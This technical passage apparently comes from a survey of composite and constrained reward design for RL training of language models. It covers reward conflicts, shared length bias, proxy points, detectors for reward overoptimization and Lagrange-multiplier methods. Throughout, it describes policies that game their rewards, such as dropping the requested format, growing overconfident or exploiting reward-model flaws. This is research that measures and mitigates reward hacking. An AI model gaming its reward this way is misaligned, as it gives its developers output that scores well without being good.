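Two rewards can conflict during training even if they are uncorrelated among the answers to each prompt, because all prompts share one set of parameters. For example, training the model to give shorter answers to one prompt may make its answers to another less accurate. *GUPO* (2026) compared the gradients from different prompts in the same GRPO batch and found that nearly all of them agreed in some batches, while several pairs conflicted in others.

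Gradients that agree early in training can also diverge later. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026) describes this when reinforcement learning is combined with a second objective, predicting several future tokens at once. At first the two gradients pointed in similar directions, and the combination helped slightly. Later they became less aligned while the prediction gradient stayed large, and the combined run fell behind a baseline. The second objective was not a reward, so this is only indirect evidence about composite rewards.

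Evidence on conflicts between rewards comes mainly from robotics. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) separates the gradient of each reward term and resolves conflicts between the task rewards and the terms that keep movement realistic. The method beat ordinary PPO by 9.5% on average. It helped most on tasks with a lot of conflict and made little difference on a quadcopter flying task that had little conflict. For language models, *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) rescales the gradients of competing objectives, but its experiments cover only Mistral-7B.

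### Agreement does not mean the components are right

When two components agree, a developer may take it as a sign that both measure quality. They may instead share a flaw. Suppose each component's score is the sum of true quality, a bonus for length, and random noise of its own, and suppose that length has nothing to do with quality. The table compares components without a length bonus to components in which length matters as much as quality. (The noise has half the variance of quality in the first row and the same variance in the second.)

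| Components | Correlation with each other | Correlation of one with quality | Correlation of a large average with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length bonus | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Length matters as much as quality | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The components agree equally well in both rows, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the bias. Averaging more components removes the independent noise but not the bonus they share. Ensembles, which combine several reward models trained for the same purpose, have the same limitation. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that earlier work found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members often make the same systematic errors.

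Rubric criteria can also share a bias. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) splits each prompt's criteria into two random halves during training, scores every response with each half, and checks whether the halves rank the responses alike. A high correlation shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on which criteria were included. But if most criteria reward additional content, both halves will favour long answers. Finding a shared bias requires evidence from outside the components or a specific suspicion to test.

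### ODIN: separating length from quality

Length is the usual suspect, and in 2024 Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *ODIN*, designed a reward model to isolate it. The model reads a response once and outputs two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Training combines three losses. The first is the usual comparison loss, applied to the sum r_Q + r_L, so together the two scores must predict which answer people preferred. The second is

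|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

which pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's toward one. The third is the absolute value of the dot product of the two output layers' weights. It makes the two scores rely on different features of the text. After training, the team discards the length score and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

The reward model was trained on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. In the test data, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs.

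| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, while accuracy fell by about one point. But when people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still chose the longer one more often than not. By these figures, it picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. One likely reason is that ODIN removes the correlation across a batch of responses to many prompts, while each test pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

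Chen and colleagues still found that ODIN improved the policies. They compared GPT-4's ratings of policies at equal average length, because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with the ordinary reward model, even when the latter also used tuned length penalties and reward caps. This held for PPO and for a simpler algorithm, ReMax. In a small study, eight student raters also preferred ODIN's answers at each of three lengths. However, ODIN addresses only a flaw that the developer has already identified and can measure.

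### Training changes the correlations

The correlation between two rewards depends partly on which responses are used to measure it. Training changes the responses the policy produces, so a correlation measured beforehand may not last. Selection alone can also create a conflict. If two normally distributed rewards with equal variance are uncorrelated and a developer keeps only the responses with total reward in the top half, the correlation among them is −0.47. In the top tenth it is −0.71, because most responses reach the top tenth by scoring very high on one component.

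Hu and colleagues observed a correlation that rose. They trained a coding model with one reward for programs that run without errors and another for programs that pass every test. Since a program must run in order to pass, the correlation within a group is

√( p(1 − q) / ( q(1 − p) ) )

where q is the share of programs that run and p the share that pass. After about 100 steps, q levelled off at around 94% while p went on rising from about 36% to 54%. Putting these averages into the formula gives an increase from roughly 0.19 to 0.27. The measured correlation also rose overall.

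Olaleye and colleagues saw the reverse in a run on school mathematics, where whitening itself caused the change. They used two rewards, one for correct answers with a weight of 1 and one for correct answers in the requested format with a weight of 0.3. For two rewards with weights a > b, whitening turns the smaller weight negative when the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for these weights. At the start of the run, nearly every correct answer was also in the requested format, so the correlation was far above 0.55.

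| Training step | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.697 | 0.277 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.806 | 0.132 | 0.19 |

At a correlation of 0.98, the whitened weights are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The negative weight penalized correct formatting, so the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. By step 50 the correlation had fallen enough that the format weight should have been positive again, but the method used a slow-moving average of past correlations. That average stayed above 0.55, which kept the format weight negative, until at least step 58. Without whitening, both rewards rose to 0.863.

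Removing a bias can have a similar side effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and a strong reward model, subtracting a penalty for length. As they raised the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on factual questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in runs without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score an unhedged answer as a confident one. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success.

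They also re-examined a published correction that adjusts reward scores for length after training. On one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all the prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics questions, all five tended to score longer answers higher.

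Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, even one that measures true quality, can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or made the policy worse, because the outcome also depends on the policy that training starts from. They recommend testing a corrected reward on the responses it produces, through best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. Developers should then report length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the points at which correlated rewards stop being useful, called proxy points, are different when the rewards are combined than when each is used alone.

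## How is the point found at which a component reward stops tracking quality?

To find a proxy point, a developer has to raise a component reward, measure quality along the way and note where quality starts to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues did this for two rewards in a dialogue task, first separately and then together.

### Two rewards for a small dialogue model

The team trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed everyday conversations. The policy reads the last few turns and writes the next one. In one example, a speaker says they really wanted to get into NYU, and the human reply in the transcript is "I am really sorry to hear that."

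Both component rewards compare the policy's reply with the human one. METEOR measures overlap in wording and counts synonyms as well as exact matches. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.48 therefore means that 48% of the policy's replies had the same intent as the human ones.

The evaluation score is an average of six other text metrics:

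E = ½ · [ (BLEU + SacreBLEU + ROUGE-2) / 3 + (unique trigrams + vocabulary size + longest reply) / 3 ]

The first three measure word overlap with the human reply, and the last three measure the variety and length of the policy's output. (A trigram is a sequence of three words.) The team rescaled each metric so that its observed range ran from 0 to 1.

They then trained policies with PPO on one reward at a time, using five random seeds for each and no KL penalty. As the reward increased, the evaluation score rose to a peak and then fell. The proxy point is the reward value at that peak. The evaluation score also rose and then fell when they plotted it against KL divergence.

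### Why the two rewards need a joint point

Training on one reward usually changes the other as well, which can put the peak in the wrong place. Let a be the reward in training and b the other one, and suppose that b follows some function g(a) during the run. The slope of the evaluation score is then

dE/da = ∂E/∂a + ∂E/∂b · g′(a)

The single-reward curve peaks where this sum is zero. At the best combination of the two rewards, both partial derivatives are zero. The two conditions generally give different values of a, unless b stays constant or has no effect on quality near the peak.

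For example, suppose that quality is E = 1 − (a − 1)² − (b − 1)², where a and b are the two rewards, and that both rewards start at 0. Quality is highest when both equal 1.

| As a rises, b … | Value of a at the peak of the single-reward curve |
|---|---|
| rises half as fast | 1.2 |
| stays at 0 | 1.0 |
| falls half as fast | 0.4 |

In the first case, the developer would set the threshold too high, because the improvement in b hides the damage from excess a. In the last case, the threshold would be far too low. If the developer set both thresholds at 0.4, quality would be 0.28 instead of 1.

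Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, using data from all ten runs, and fitted a polynomial surface of degree 10. Such a surface can take absurd values where there are few measurements, so they estimated the density of the data and hid the regions where it was too low. The highest remaining point was the joint proxy point, which differed from the points found for each reward separately. They then used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

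No run had reached that joint point, so its evaluation score was a prediction from the fitted surface. The fit may be unreliable, because a polynomial of total degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients and the measurements came from only ten runs, each of which traces a single path across the plane. The team describes its method for hiding regions as purely heuristic. The approach also scales badly, since a polynomial of the same degree has 286 coefficients for three rewards and 3,003 for five.

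### Testing the thresholds

The best way to check the prediction is to train toward the joint point and evaluate the resulting policies. The team did this with a constrained method, explained in the next section, that steers each reward to its threshold while keeping the policy close to the starting model. Policies trained with the joint thresholds scored higher in evaluation than policies trained with the separate ones.

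They also tried lowering both thresholds by 10%, to about 0.21 and 0.43, and raising both by 10%, to about 0.25 and 0.53. With the lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy soon met them and could start moving back toward the starting model. But the score levelled off lower than with the original thresholds. With the higher thresholds, results were also worse, because the distance from the starting model had little effect on training and both rewards kept rising past their useful range.

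These tests support the joint point only coarsely. METEOR spanned about 0.05 in the plot of the runs that maximized it, so a 10% change, or 0.023, is nearly half that range. The team moved both thresholds in the same direction each time, so the tests don't show whether a higher METEOR threshold with a lower intent threshold would have done better. The raised pair also lies just outside the range of the plotted surface. The policy may have been unable to reach it, in which case the poor result is better explained by an impossible target than by overoptimization.

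### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Fitting the surface took ten training runs of 128,000 steps, each lasting eight to ten hours on one GPU, before the constrained run could begin. To reduce this computation, Moskovitz and colleagues tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run with the Nelder–Mead method, a 1965 search procedure that uses measurements of a function but not its gradient.

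With two rewards, Nelder–Mead keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. (The general name is a simplex, which has one more corner than there are rewards.) The policy trains toward each pair in turn, and the developer measures the evaluation score when it arrives. The method then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two:

θ_new = θ_mid + (θ_mid − θ_worst)

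Suppose the three METEOR and intent pairs are (0.16, 0.42), (0.18, 0.44) and (0.17, 0.46), and the first is the worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.175, 0.45), so the search next tries (0.19, 0.48), which is the same distance from the midpoint as the worst pair but on the opposite side. If this is the best pair so far, the search also tries one twice as far from the midpoint, at (0.205, 0.51). If it is a poor choice, the search tries a point between the midpoint and the old worst pair. If that fails too, the search moves the other two pairs toward the best of the original three.

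The team needed three safeguards to make this work:

- The first triangle consists of small random changes to the starting model's own scores. With thresholds drawn from the full range, the search proposed pairs that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.
- Each pair gets at most one eighth of the total training steps. If the policy has not arrived by then, the evaluation score comes from wherever it is.
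- If a proposed pair is within 5% of one that the policy has already reached, the search reuses the old evaluation score.

The search ran for 256,000 steps, or about 20 hours. The surface method needs about 1.4 million steps, including the final constrained run, which is more than five times as many. The team reports that the search produced strong evaluation scores. Its triangles moved uphill on the surface the team had fitted earlier. Of the two searches shown, one reached the surface's highest point and the other stopped at a lower peak, because Nelder–Mead evaluates only nearby points and can't distinguish a local maximum from a global one.

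The task may also have been unusually easy. The team acknowledges that, because few combinations of METEOR and intent are attainable, there was a moderate chance that the first triangle already contained a good pair. They recommend tests with more than two rewards. As an alternative method, they suggest Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of all the measurements so far and uses it to choose the next one.

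### Does the value of a reward determine quality?

Moskovitz and colleagues chose the six metrics in the evaluation score so that overoptimization would appear for both rewards, and say that they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can find a peak where one exists, but not how common such peaks are among the rewards developers use. Half of the evaluation score also measures word overlap with the human reply, as METEOR does, so the score is not independent of METEOR.

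Both the fitted surface and the reuse of old scores in the Nelder–Mead search rely on a more basic assumption, that a given pair of reward values always goes with about the same quality. But very different policies can earn the same reward. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs by Yang and colleagues, dropping half the rubric criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's score late in training by seven points. Yet the policies earned almost the same share of the available training reward, 94.8% without dropout and 95.7% with it, so a threshold at 94% would not have distinguished them.

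Quality can also change after a reward has reached its threshold. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) held a reward model's score near its threshold and found that the gold score kept changing. They concluded that the reward alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimization begins. A developer who uses thresholds therefore has to keep measuring quality after the policy reaches them.

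### Can one threshold suit every prompt?

The thresholds so far apply to a reward's average over all prompts. If some prompts allow higher rewards than others, a policy can have the right average and still behave wrongly on individual prompts. Suppose quality peaks at a reward of 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.4 on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The correct average is 0.6, but a policy that scores 0.6 on every prompt also meets this threshold, even though it falls short on the easy prompts and overoptimizes the hard ones.

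The loss for a reward model trained on comparisons depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding any amount c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2 may therefore mean an excellent answer to one prompt and a mediocre answer to another. With a fixed set of prompts, these offsets add a constant to the average score, so a threshold on the average can still work. But the developer would have to find that threshold again after changing the mix of prompts, and could not apply it to each prompt separately.

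In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in image generation. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and scored them with ICT, a reward that measures how well an image matches its text. They found that the highest scores differed from prompt to prompt. They argue that using a single target score for all prompts causes overoptimization. If the target is higher than good images for a prompt can score, the model can get closer to it only by producing bad images that score well.

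The formal argument concerns a loss of the form C − Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(x), where C is the common target. Because C is a constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, and the loss pushes every reward up without limit. The argument therefore applies to ordinary weighted sums, and only partly to constrained training, where the pressure on a reward stops once its average reaches the threshold.

PG-OT gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, the image model generates 50 images per prompt, and four reward models score them. Two of these, ICT and CLIP, measure how well the image matches the text, and the other two, HP and HPS, predict human preferences. For each prompt, the method keeps the images on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. Training then moves the scores of new images toward that frontier, using optimal transport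 to match the two sets of scores with the smallest total squared distance between them. Computing the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the total training time.

PG-OT also has GPT-4o inspect sample images every 100 steps for known signs of damage. If it finds any, it removes the reward that seems responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. In the main run, it removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. Once the remaining rewards are stable, PG-OT replaces the precomputed frontiers with ones it builds from current images.

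The table compares versions of the method with the starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. The team tried four weighted sums, and the table shows the one with the highest share of images that improved on all four rewards.

| Method | Images better on ICT and HP | Images better on all four rewards | Images worse on all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Separate limit for each prompt and reward | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
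| Precomputed frontiers with optimal transport | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| The same, with GPT-4o removing rewards | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Giving each prompt its own limits alone did no better than the weighted sum on ICT and HP, and did worse on all four rewards together. Most of the improvement came after GPT-4o had removed the two less reliable rewards and the frontiers began to update. In a study with 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred the full method's images in 79.6% of comparisons with the weighted sum and 68.8% of comparisons with the version that used separate limits.

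PG-OT's frontiers also differ from proxy points, because they mark the best scores among 50 samples from the starting model, and nobody measured whether quality would fall beyond them. They are probably safe targets, since the starting model already produces images that score this high, but they may be too low. The case for prompt-specific thresholds in language models therefore depends mainly on the reasoning about averages and offsets.

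### Newer methods with less access to true quality

Much of the recent work on finding these points in larger models is about when to stop a training run that optimizes a single reward or a single total of several rewards. The methods differ in how much information about true quality they require.

The most direct approach is to have a strong judge score the policy's outputs at regular intervals, as Yang and colleagues did. They explain that an imperfect judge can still be useful, because if its scores are always too high or too low by the same amount, the whole curve moves up or down but the peak stays where it is. The method can fail if the judge's errors change as the policy changes, for example if the judge gives unfairly low scores to a style that the policy gradually adopts.

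Evaluation scores are noisy, so a single drop may not reflect a real decline. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cluster of training jobs, some of which overoptimized their reward, and stopped any job whose evaluation score fell twice in a row. With an evaluation after every 15% of a run, this rule caught 99% of the overoptimizing jobs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. When the rule required four drops, it almost never stopped a job. Evaluating after every 5% of a run instead of every 30% raised the computing time saved from less than 1% to 24%. The simulated curves had clear peaks by design, so these numbers are useful for planning evaluations but are weak evidence of how reliable the rule would be in real training.

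Another option is to measure quality once, before choosing how hard to optimize. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this for best-of-n sampling. They convert each reward score to its percentile u among the starting model's responses. (If a developer computes percentiles separately for each prompt, the offsets c(x) no longer matter.) If q(u) is the average true quality of responses at percentile u, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of n responses is

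f(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

and at a peak its derivative is zero:

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Their HedgeTune algorithm estimates q from a sample of responses that have both scores, then solves this equation for n. For example, if q(u) = u − u¹⁰, quality rises until about the 77th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The formula gives f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10), which peaks at n = √10 ≈ 3.16, and the best whole number is 3. The expected quality is 0.41 for a single response, 0.52 for the best of three and 0.15 for the best of 50.

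If quality has a single peak as the reward score rises, f has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state that this is true for any bounded measure of quality, but there are exceptions. If quality recovers slightly among the very highest scores, for example because q also includes the term 0.2u¹⁰⁰, f has a second turning point near n = 170, where it stops falling and begins to rise. A developer should therefore look at the whole curve, even with one reward. The method also relies on samples from the starting model, whereas reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting model would almost never give.

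Other methods look for warning signs without a judge of true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues use the policy's own probabilities. They give the policy the rubric, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and then compute how probable those responses are without the rubric. The score is

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it

This number is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted to. In four training runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from their panel of stronger judges, and it always peaked within 100 steps of that score. But the reward from the training judge kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it. An error of 100 steps can still hurt performance. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200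 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look inside the reward model instead. They train it to compress each response into a short list of numbers, z, that keeps mainly what is relevant to human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that showed reward hacking were far from the starting model's responses in this compressed form. The method measures that distance as

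D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of z for the starting model's responses. If z is normally distributed, a known statistical distribution gives the chance of so large a distance, and the method flags responses for which that chance is below 1%. About 1% of the starting model's own responses would therefore be flagged, and a much higher share during training is a reason to stop. One weakness is that a response can also be unusual because it is better than anything the starting model writes.

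*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes a more theoretical approach. It treats rewards as directions in space, so the angle between two rewards measures how much they differ. The method needs only an upper limit on the angle between the training reward and the true one, which the developer has to guess. Training stops before any reward within that limit would begin to fall. This protects against the worst case, but it can end training while the true reward is still rising.

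None of these signals identifies which component of a composite reward has passed its proxy point. Ba and colleagues tested whether simple statistics could identify it in a run where human experts had seen damage from HPS beginning at step 200. The averages and spreads of the four rewards showed no clear break at that step. A measure of how far each reward's distribution had shifted at least doubled for all four rewards at once, so it did not single out HPS. GPT-4o could attribute the damage because overoptimizing each image reward produces a recognizable flaw, such as vertical stripes for HPS and blurred texture for CLIP. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. A similar method for text would need a list of the flaws that each component reward tends to produce.

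## How do Lagrange multipliers turn thresholds into changing weights?

Once a developer has chosen thresholds, training has to bring each component reward to its threshold and hold it there. A fixed weight is poorly suited to this because it pushes just as hard after the component reaches the threshold as before. A Lagrange multiplier rises while the component misses its threshold and falls once the component passes it.

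### The constrained problem

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. A constrained Markov decision process adds further rewards, each with a threshold. The problem is then to

maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, N

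where vᵢ(π) is the average of reward i over the responses of policy π, and θᵢ is its threshold. A developer can reverse the sign to cap a reward, or use an equals sign to hold the reward at exactly θᵢ. The remaining quantity, v₀, is the objective, which training raises as far as the constraints allow. Moskovitz and colleagues mostly used the negative KL divergence from the starting model as the objective, so the policy should change as little as possible while still reaching the thresholds.

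The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraints in one formula:

L(π, λ) = v₀(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ ( vᵢ(π) − θᵢ )

Each λᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier. If the multipliers stay fixed, the thresholds only add a constant, and the policy is training on an ordinary weighted sum. But here the policy maximizes L while the multipliers minimize it. When a component is below its threshold, its bracket is negative, so a larger multiplier lowers L. The update for each multiplier is

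λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ + η ( θᵢ − vᵢ ) )

where η is the step size. Researchers call this update dual ascent, because in a problem written as minimization the multipliers maximize the Lagrangian. With the signs used here they minimize it, so some papers call the same update dual descent. An equality constraint omits the maximum with zero, so the multiplier can become negative and push the component down.

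### One round of training

A run in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments had 100 rounds. Each round has six steps:

1. The policy writes replies to a random sample of prompts.
2. Each component reward scores the replies, and a separate value function for each reward converts its scores into advantages.
3. The algorithm compares each component's average with its threshold.
4. Each multiplier moves up or down according to the difference.
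5. The multipliers combine the separate advantages into one.
6. PPO updates the policy with the combined advantage.

Their own code updates the multipliers after the policy, but the steps repeat, so the order matters little.

For constraints of the "at least" kind, the combined advantage is

A = ( N − Σᵢ σ(λᵢ) ) · A₀ + Σᵢ σ(λᵢ) · Aᵢ

where A₀ is the advantage for the objective and σ is the logistic function, which keeps each component's weight between 0 and 1. Without such a bound, the multiplier of a constraint that the policy cannot meet would grow forever and drown out everything else. The weights always add up to N. With two constraints, the objective has a weight of 1 when both multipliers are 0, and almost no weight when both are large. For equality constraints, the team replaced σ with the hyperbolic tangent, which ranges from −1 to 1 and so allows negative weights.

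Bounded multipliers can be slow to come down. Each update is proportional to the slope of σ, which is 0.25 at a multiplier of 0 but only about 0.018 at a multiplier of 4. Momentum, a common optimizer setting that carries part of each step into the next, makes this worse because a multiplier can keep rising after the policy has met the constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used a momentum of only 0.1.

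They also changed how the algorithm measures a constraint. The value functions are inaccurate early in training, so their estimates can make a constraint look satisfied when it is not, or the reverse. The team replaced these estimates with the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards the policy actually received over the rest of the reply.

GRPO needs a different precaution, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Suppose an objective and two constraints are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and each has a weight of 1. If the first constraint's multiplier rises from 1 to 4, the standard deviation of the total doubles. The constraint's weight in the update therefore only doubles, while the weights of the objective and the other constraint fall by half.

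*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by standardizing each component separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then applying the multipliers to the resulting advantages. This no longer optimizes exactly the original Lagrangian, because standardizing rescales each component. But in the paper's tests on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, the constraints held better and task performance was as good or better.

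### A worked example

Suppose that the objective is to minimize KL divergence, and that the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a fixed multiplier λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( λ r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, give the general version of this formula, with a sum of weighted rewards in the exponent. High-reward responses become more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Multiplying a normal distribution by this exponential moves its centre by λ and leaves its spread unchanged, so the average reward of the new policy is simply λ. Its KL divergence from the starting model is λ²/2.

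Let the threshold be 1.5 and the step size 0.5, and start the multiplier at 0.

| Round | Multiplier | Average reward | Shortfall | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.3125 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 1.3125 | 0.1875 | 1.40625 |

The shortfall halves in each round, and the multiplier approaches 1.5. This equals the threshold only because the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation were 2, the right weight would be 0.375, though the threshold would still be an average reward of 1.5.

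Now add a second component with the same distribution, a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and a threshold of 1.0. Raising the weight on either component now raises both averages:

v₁ = λ₁ + 0.8 λ₂

v₂ = 0.8 λ₁ + λ₂

The result depends on the kind of constraint that the developer puts on the second component.

| Second component must be | λ₁ | λ₂ | First average | Second average | KL divergence |
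|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1.0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| exactly 1.0 | 1.94 | −0.56 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.18 |

With an "at least" constraint, the second component rises to 1.2 even though its multiplier is zero, because raising the first component also raises the second. The multiplier cannot go below zero to counter this. If 1.0 is the proxy point, the policy is now overoptimizing a reward that has no weight. An equality constraint prevents this by giving the second component a negative weight, and the first then needs a larger weight to stay at 1.5. An upper limit of 1.0 would give the same result. In both cases, the policy moves only slightly further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 1.18 instead of 1.13.

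### Four objectives

Moskovitz and colleagues tried four methods of training toward their thresholds for METEOR and intent. Two of the methods, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, are named after the letters used for their multipliers.

| Method | What training maximizes | Constraint on each component |
|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Equal to its threshold |
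| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the components | At most its threshold |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the weighted squared distances from the thresholds | None |

They compared these with ordinary PPO on a weighted sum. To make the comparison fair, they chose the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten preliminary runs each, the same number they had used to find the thresholds. PPO's weights were 0.5 for METEOR and 1.0 for intent.

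Over five random seeds, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher evaluation scores than the other methods, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. The components behaved as in the Gaussian example. Under ξ-PPO, both components settled near their thresholds, while under µ-PPO, intent kept rising past its threshold. The team suggests that this overshoot may explain µ-PPO's lower final score.

The team then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long without changing their settings, using three seeds. ξ-PPO's evaluation score held up better, which supports the argument that fixed weights suit only a particular length of training, whereas multipliers keep adjusting.

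These comparisons don't isolate the effect of changing weights, because the methods also had different objectives. PPO maximized the rewards, with a penalty adjusted toward a target KL divergence of 0.5. Once ξ-PPO had met the thresholds, its objective was to minimize the divergence. Since the evaluation score had fallen at high KL divergence in the earlier runs, some of ξ-PPO's advantage may come from staying closer to the starting model.

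PPO-SAT still needs fixed weights. Also, as Moskovitz and colleagues write the formula, the squared penalty applies to individual rewards, and the intent reward for a single reply is always 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, a reply with the right intent has a penalty of 0.27 and one with the wrong intent has a penalty of 0.23, so the intent penalty alone slightly favours the wrong intent. A multiplier avoids this problem because it responds to the average reward.

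All-PPO kept both components below their thresholds but scored worse than µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, which the team attributes to instability. All-PPO's objective pushes each component up while the constraint pushes it down. In one plotted run, the average intent reward swung between roughly 0.25 and 0.65.

### When fixed weights give the same policy

In the Gaussian example, ordinary training with weights fixed at 1.94 and −0.56 from the start, and a KL coefficient of 1, would have had the same best policy as training with thresholds. Duality theory explains when fixed weights can replace thresholds in this way.

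For any multipliers λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. A policy that meets its "at least" constraints has no negative brackets, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its objective. D(λ) is therefore an upper limit on how well any policy can do under the constraints. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this limit as low as possible. Strong duality holds if the lowest limit equals the best result that a policy can achieve under the constraints. In the example with one component,

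D(λ) = λ²/2 − 1.5λ

which has its minimum of −1.125 at λ = 1.5. The best policy that meets the threshold has a KL divergence of 1.125, so its objective is also −1.125.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for constrained reinforcement learning in general. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every constraint with a margin (Slater's condition). It also allows the policy to be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. If one such policy is very helpful and another very safe, a third can achieve any chosen weighted average of their expected rewards. The curve of best trade-offs therefore has no inward dents, which a weighted sum would miss, so varying the weights traces the same curve as varying the thresholds.

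Huang and colleagues apply this to language models with a KL penalty. Once a developer knows the optimal multipliers, the constrained problem becomes ordinary training on one fixed reward. A later section explains how Huang and colleagues compute the multipliers before training. In theory, then, these constraints do not produce better policies than the best weighted sum. But the best weights may be ones a developer would never try, such as the example's negative weight on a component the developer wanted to raise from 0 to 1.0.

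A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so the equivalence is only approximate in practice. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, proves that the duality gap depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for neural networks in general.

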